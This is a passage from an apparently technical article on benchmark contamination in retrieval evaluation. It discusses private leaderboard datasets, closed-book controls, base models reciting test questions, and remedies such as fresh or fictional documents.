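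A relative gap or a change in rank still doesn't prove overfitting, because a model may just be worse at the kinds of text in the private part. Seven of the 13 private datasets are in German, French or Japanese, while only four of the 20 open ones include languages other than English. A commenter on the launch post noticed that English-only models tended to do worse on the private datasets, which could be due to language alone. Comparing models on only the English datasets avoids this problem. BM25 would again be a natural baseline, but the maintainers used it to help build one of the German legal datasets, so it has an advantage there.

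Private datasets may also be familiar to a model. One of the finance datasets is derived from TAT-QA, which is public. Another combines FiQA with other material, so a model trained on FiQA would have an advantage on it. Still, secrecy makes it much harder for developers to keep adjusting a model until its private score rises.

A change to MTEB's code removed the column of private results from the leaderboard and excluded the private tasks from the ranking, so the average score now covers only the open datasets. A note on the leaderboard page, still there on 30 November 2026, calls the removal temporary and links to an announcement, issue 3934 on GitHub, but doesn't itself give a reason. For now, readers can't use the ranking to detect overfitting to the open datasets. Tateno acknowledges the same limitation in his small version of RTEB, which includes only open datasets.

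### Asking without the documents

A simpler check, the closed-book control, uses answer scores. Dua and colleagues ran it with the 540-billion-parameter model PaLM. The table compares PaLM's token F1 with that of their small retrieval system before any adaptation to the target data.

| Dataset | PaLM, no documents | Small system, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| SearchQA (quiz clues) | 61.5 | 34.6 |
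| Quasar-T (trivia) | 55.3 | 34.9 |
| COLIEE (Japanese statutes) | 53.0 | 46.8 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 32.0 | 45.3 |
| Quasar-S (software) | 23.7 | 10.2 |
| CliCR (case reports) | 10.8 | 6.1 |
| NewsQA (news) | 8.7 | 18.5 |

PaLM did better on five of the seven datasets, but the comparison is uneven because PaLM was given eight examples from each target dataset and is about 700 times as large as the 770-million-parameter reader. PaLM's score of 53.0 on COLIEE means little, since most answers there are "yes" or "no" and always giving the more common one would score about 51.

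A system can score 61.5 on SearchQA without a retriever, so a similar end-to-end score is no evidence that a system's retriever works. This doesn't mean that retrieval is useless for trivia. SearchQA can still test a retriever by itself, because hit@k doesn't depend on what the generator remembers.

Running the same generator with and without documents is a fairer comparison, but the gain also depends on how much the generator already knows. Let m be the share of questions that it answers correctly from memory, and r the share of the remaining questions that it gets right with the documents. If the documents never spoil an answer that the model already knew,

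score = m + (1 − m) × r

Suppose a better retriever raises r from 0.5 to 0.7. If m is 0.6, the score rises from 0.80 to 0.88. If m is 0.1, it rises from 0.55 to 0.73. The same improvement in retrieval raises the score less than half as much on the dataset where the model can answer more questions from memory.

The formula also gives an estimate of r, which is (score − m) / (1 − m). In the tests by Misrahi and colleagues, retrieval raised Llama-3-8B's score by 0.31 on film plots but only 0.20 on SearchQA. Without documents, the model had scored 0.32 on film plots and 0.55 on SearchQA, so r is about 0.46 for film plots and 0.44 for SearchQA. The documents therefore helped about equally with what the model didn't know. These figures are rough because the scores include partial credit and documents sometimes turn a correct answer into a wrong one, as the course syllabi showed.

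A benchmark builder could instead discard every question that a model answers from memory. The remaining questions would be unusually hard for that model, and the next model might know many of the answers. It seems better to keep all the questions and repeat the closed-book run for each new generator. That run doesn't show whether a model learned an answer from general training text or from the benchmark itself, but in either case the answer score doesn't measure retrieval.

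### Test questions in the training data

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) looks for the test questions themselves in models' output. The researchers studied four base models, which are language models that have only been pretrained. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model reproduced it in full, along with any answer options and the reference answer, and none of this was in the prompt.

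ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the programming problems in HumanEval, 85.4% of the science questions in OpenBookQA and 80.1% of the arithmetic problems in GSM8K. It copied the misspelling "examble" from one of the programming problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval, 0.8% of GSM8K and nothing from OpenBookQA. Leakage can therefore compromise a benchmark for one model but not for another.

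None of the 20 benchmarks in the study tests retrieval from a document collection. The closest is TriviaQA, a question set that some retrieval researchers use, and no model reproduced more than 0.3% of it. This is mildly reassuring, but the method detects only text that a model reproduces almost word for word, and a model can answer a trivia question correctly without having memorised the question. HumanEval may matter more for retrieval because it is one of RTEB's open datasets. If developers build an embedding model on a base model that can reproduce both the problems and their solutions, the embedding model's HumanEval score is probably a poor measure of how well it would search unfamiliar code.

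The researchers also calculated an Anti-Hack score, which counts every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models. The other three lost 1.3 to 5.0 points.

This adjustment is too harsh to estimate ability. ERNIE solved every HumanEval problem, including the six it didn't recite, yet its adjusted score is 3.7. On GSM8K, the published figures imply that it solved about 92% of the leaked problems and 86% of the others. The difference is small, either because ERNIE is good at such problems anyway or because it had memorised more of them than the method detected. The new ranking is therefore better evidence of which models' scores to distrust than of which model is weakest.

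Changing a familiar test can expose overfitting even when a model doesn't recite anything. The same study ran two coding agents on 89 tasks before and after changes to the requirements or the starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The new versions may be harder, which could explain some of the drop, so differences between models are again more informative. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) reports that two embedding models scored 92.0 and 92.3 on Banking77, a text classification set of bank customers' queries, but 79.6 and 87.6 on a harder version. Whatever the cause, the harder version showed an 8-point difference between the models that was not visible on the original.

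### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to use documents newer than the model. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes ArxivRollBench, whose editions each use six months of recent scientific papers from eight fields. Software cuts the papers into fragments, and models must put fragments in order, fill in gaps or predict what comes next. This avoids the cost of human annotation, and the two latest editions are small to limit the cost of running the models.

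A retrieval benchmark would take more work to renew in this way, because every edition would also need realistic questions and relevance labels. Each edition also becomes less useful once new models have trained on it, and scores from different editions aren't strictly comparable. New documents don't necessarily come from a new domain. Training on older scientific papers is unlikely to give a model the findings of a new one, but it does prepare the model for how such papers are written. New documents protect against memorised answers much better than against training on similar data.

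Fictional documents can rule out memorised answers almost completely. For RIKER, Roig fills a database with invented facts, such as who rents which property and for how much. A program then uses templates to turn these records into leases. The answers also come from the database, even for questions like how much total rent a landlord receives in a given month. RIKER therefore needs neither annotators nor an LLM judge, and a different random seed produces a new set of documents and questions.

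Documents generated from templates are less realistic, because someone has to design the database and templates for each type of document, and the resulting leases vary only in ways the designer thought of. Roig argues that a system that fails on RIKER will also fail on real documents, but doesn't claim that success on RIKER guarantees success on them. The argument about failure may be too strong for retrieval, since hundreds of leases from the same templates could be harder to tell apart than a company's actual files. Roig gave models up to 200,000 tokens of documents directly, so the experiments tested reading rather than search. Language models can write more varied fictional documents, as in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, but they tend to repeat themselves.

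Private datasets can use real documents and questions, but outsiders have to trust the results because they can't inspect a surprising one or find a wrong label. The maintainers also have to run every new model themselves, and stephantul notes that keeping such a leaderboard up to date takes substantial effort. The dataset can also become less secret with use, because testing a commercial model through its online service sends the questions to the company that runs it.

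A company's internal documents are already a private collection, and a public model is unlikely to have trained on them. The company would still have to collect questions and label the relevant passages, and nobody outside could check its results.
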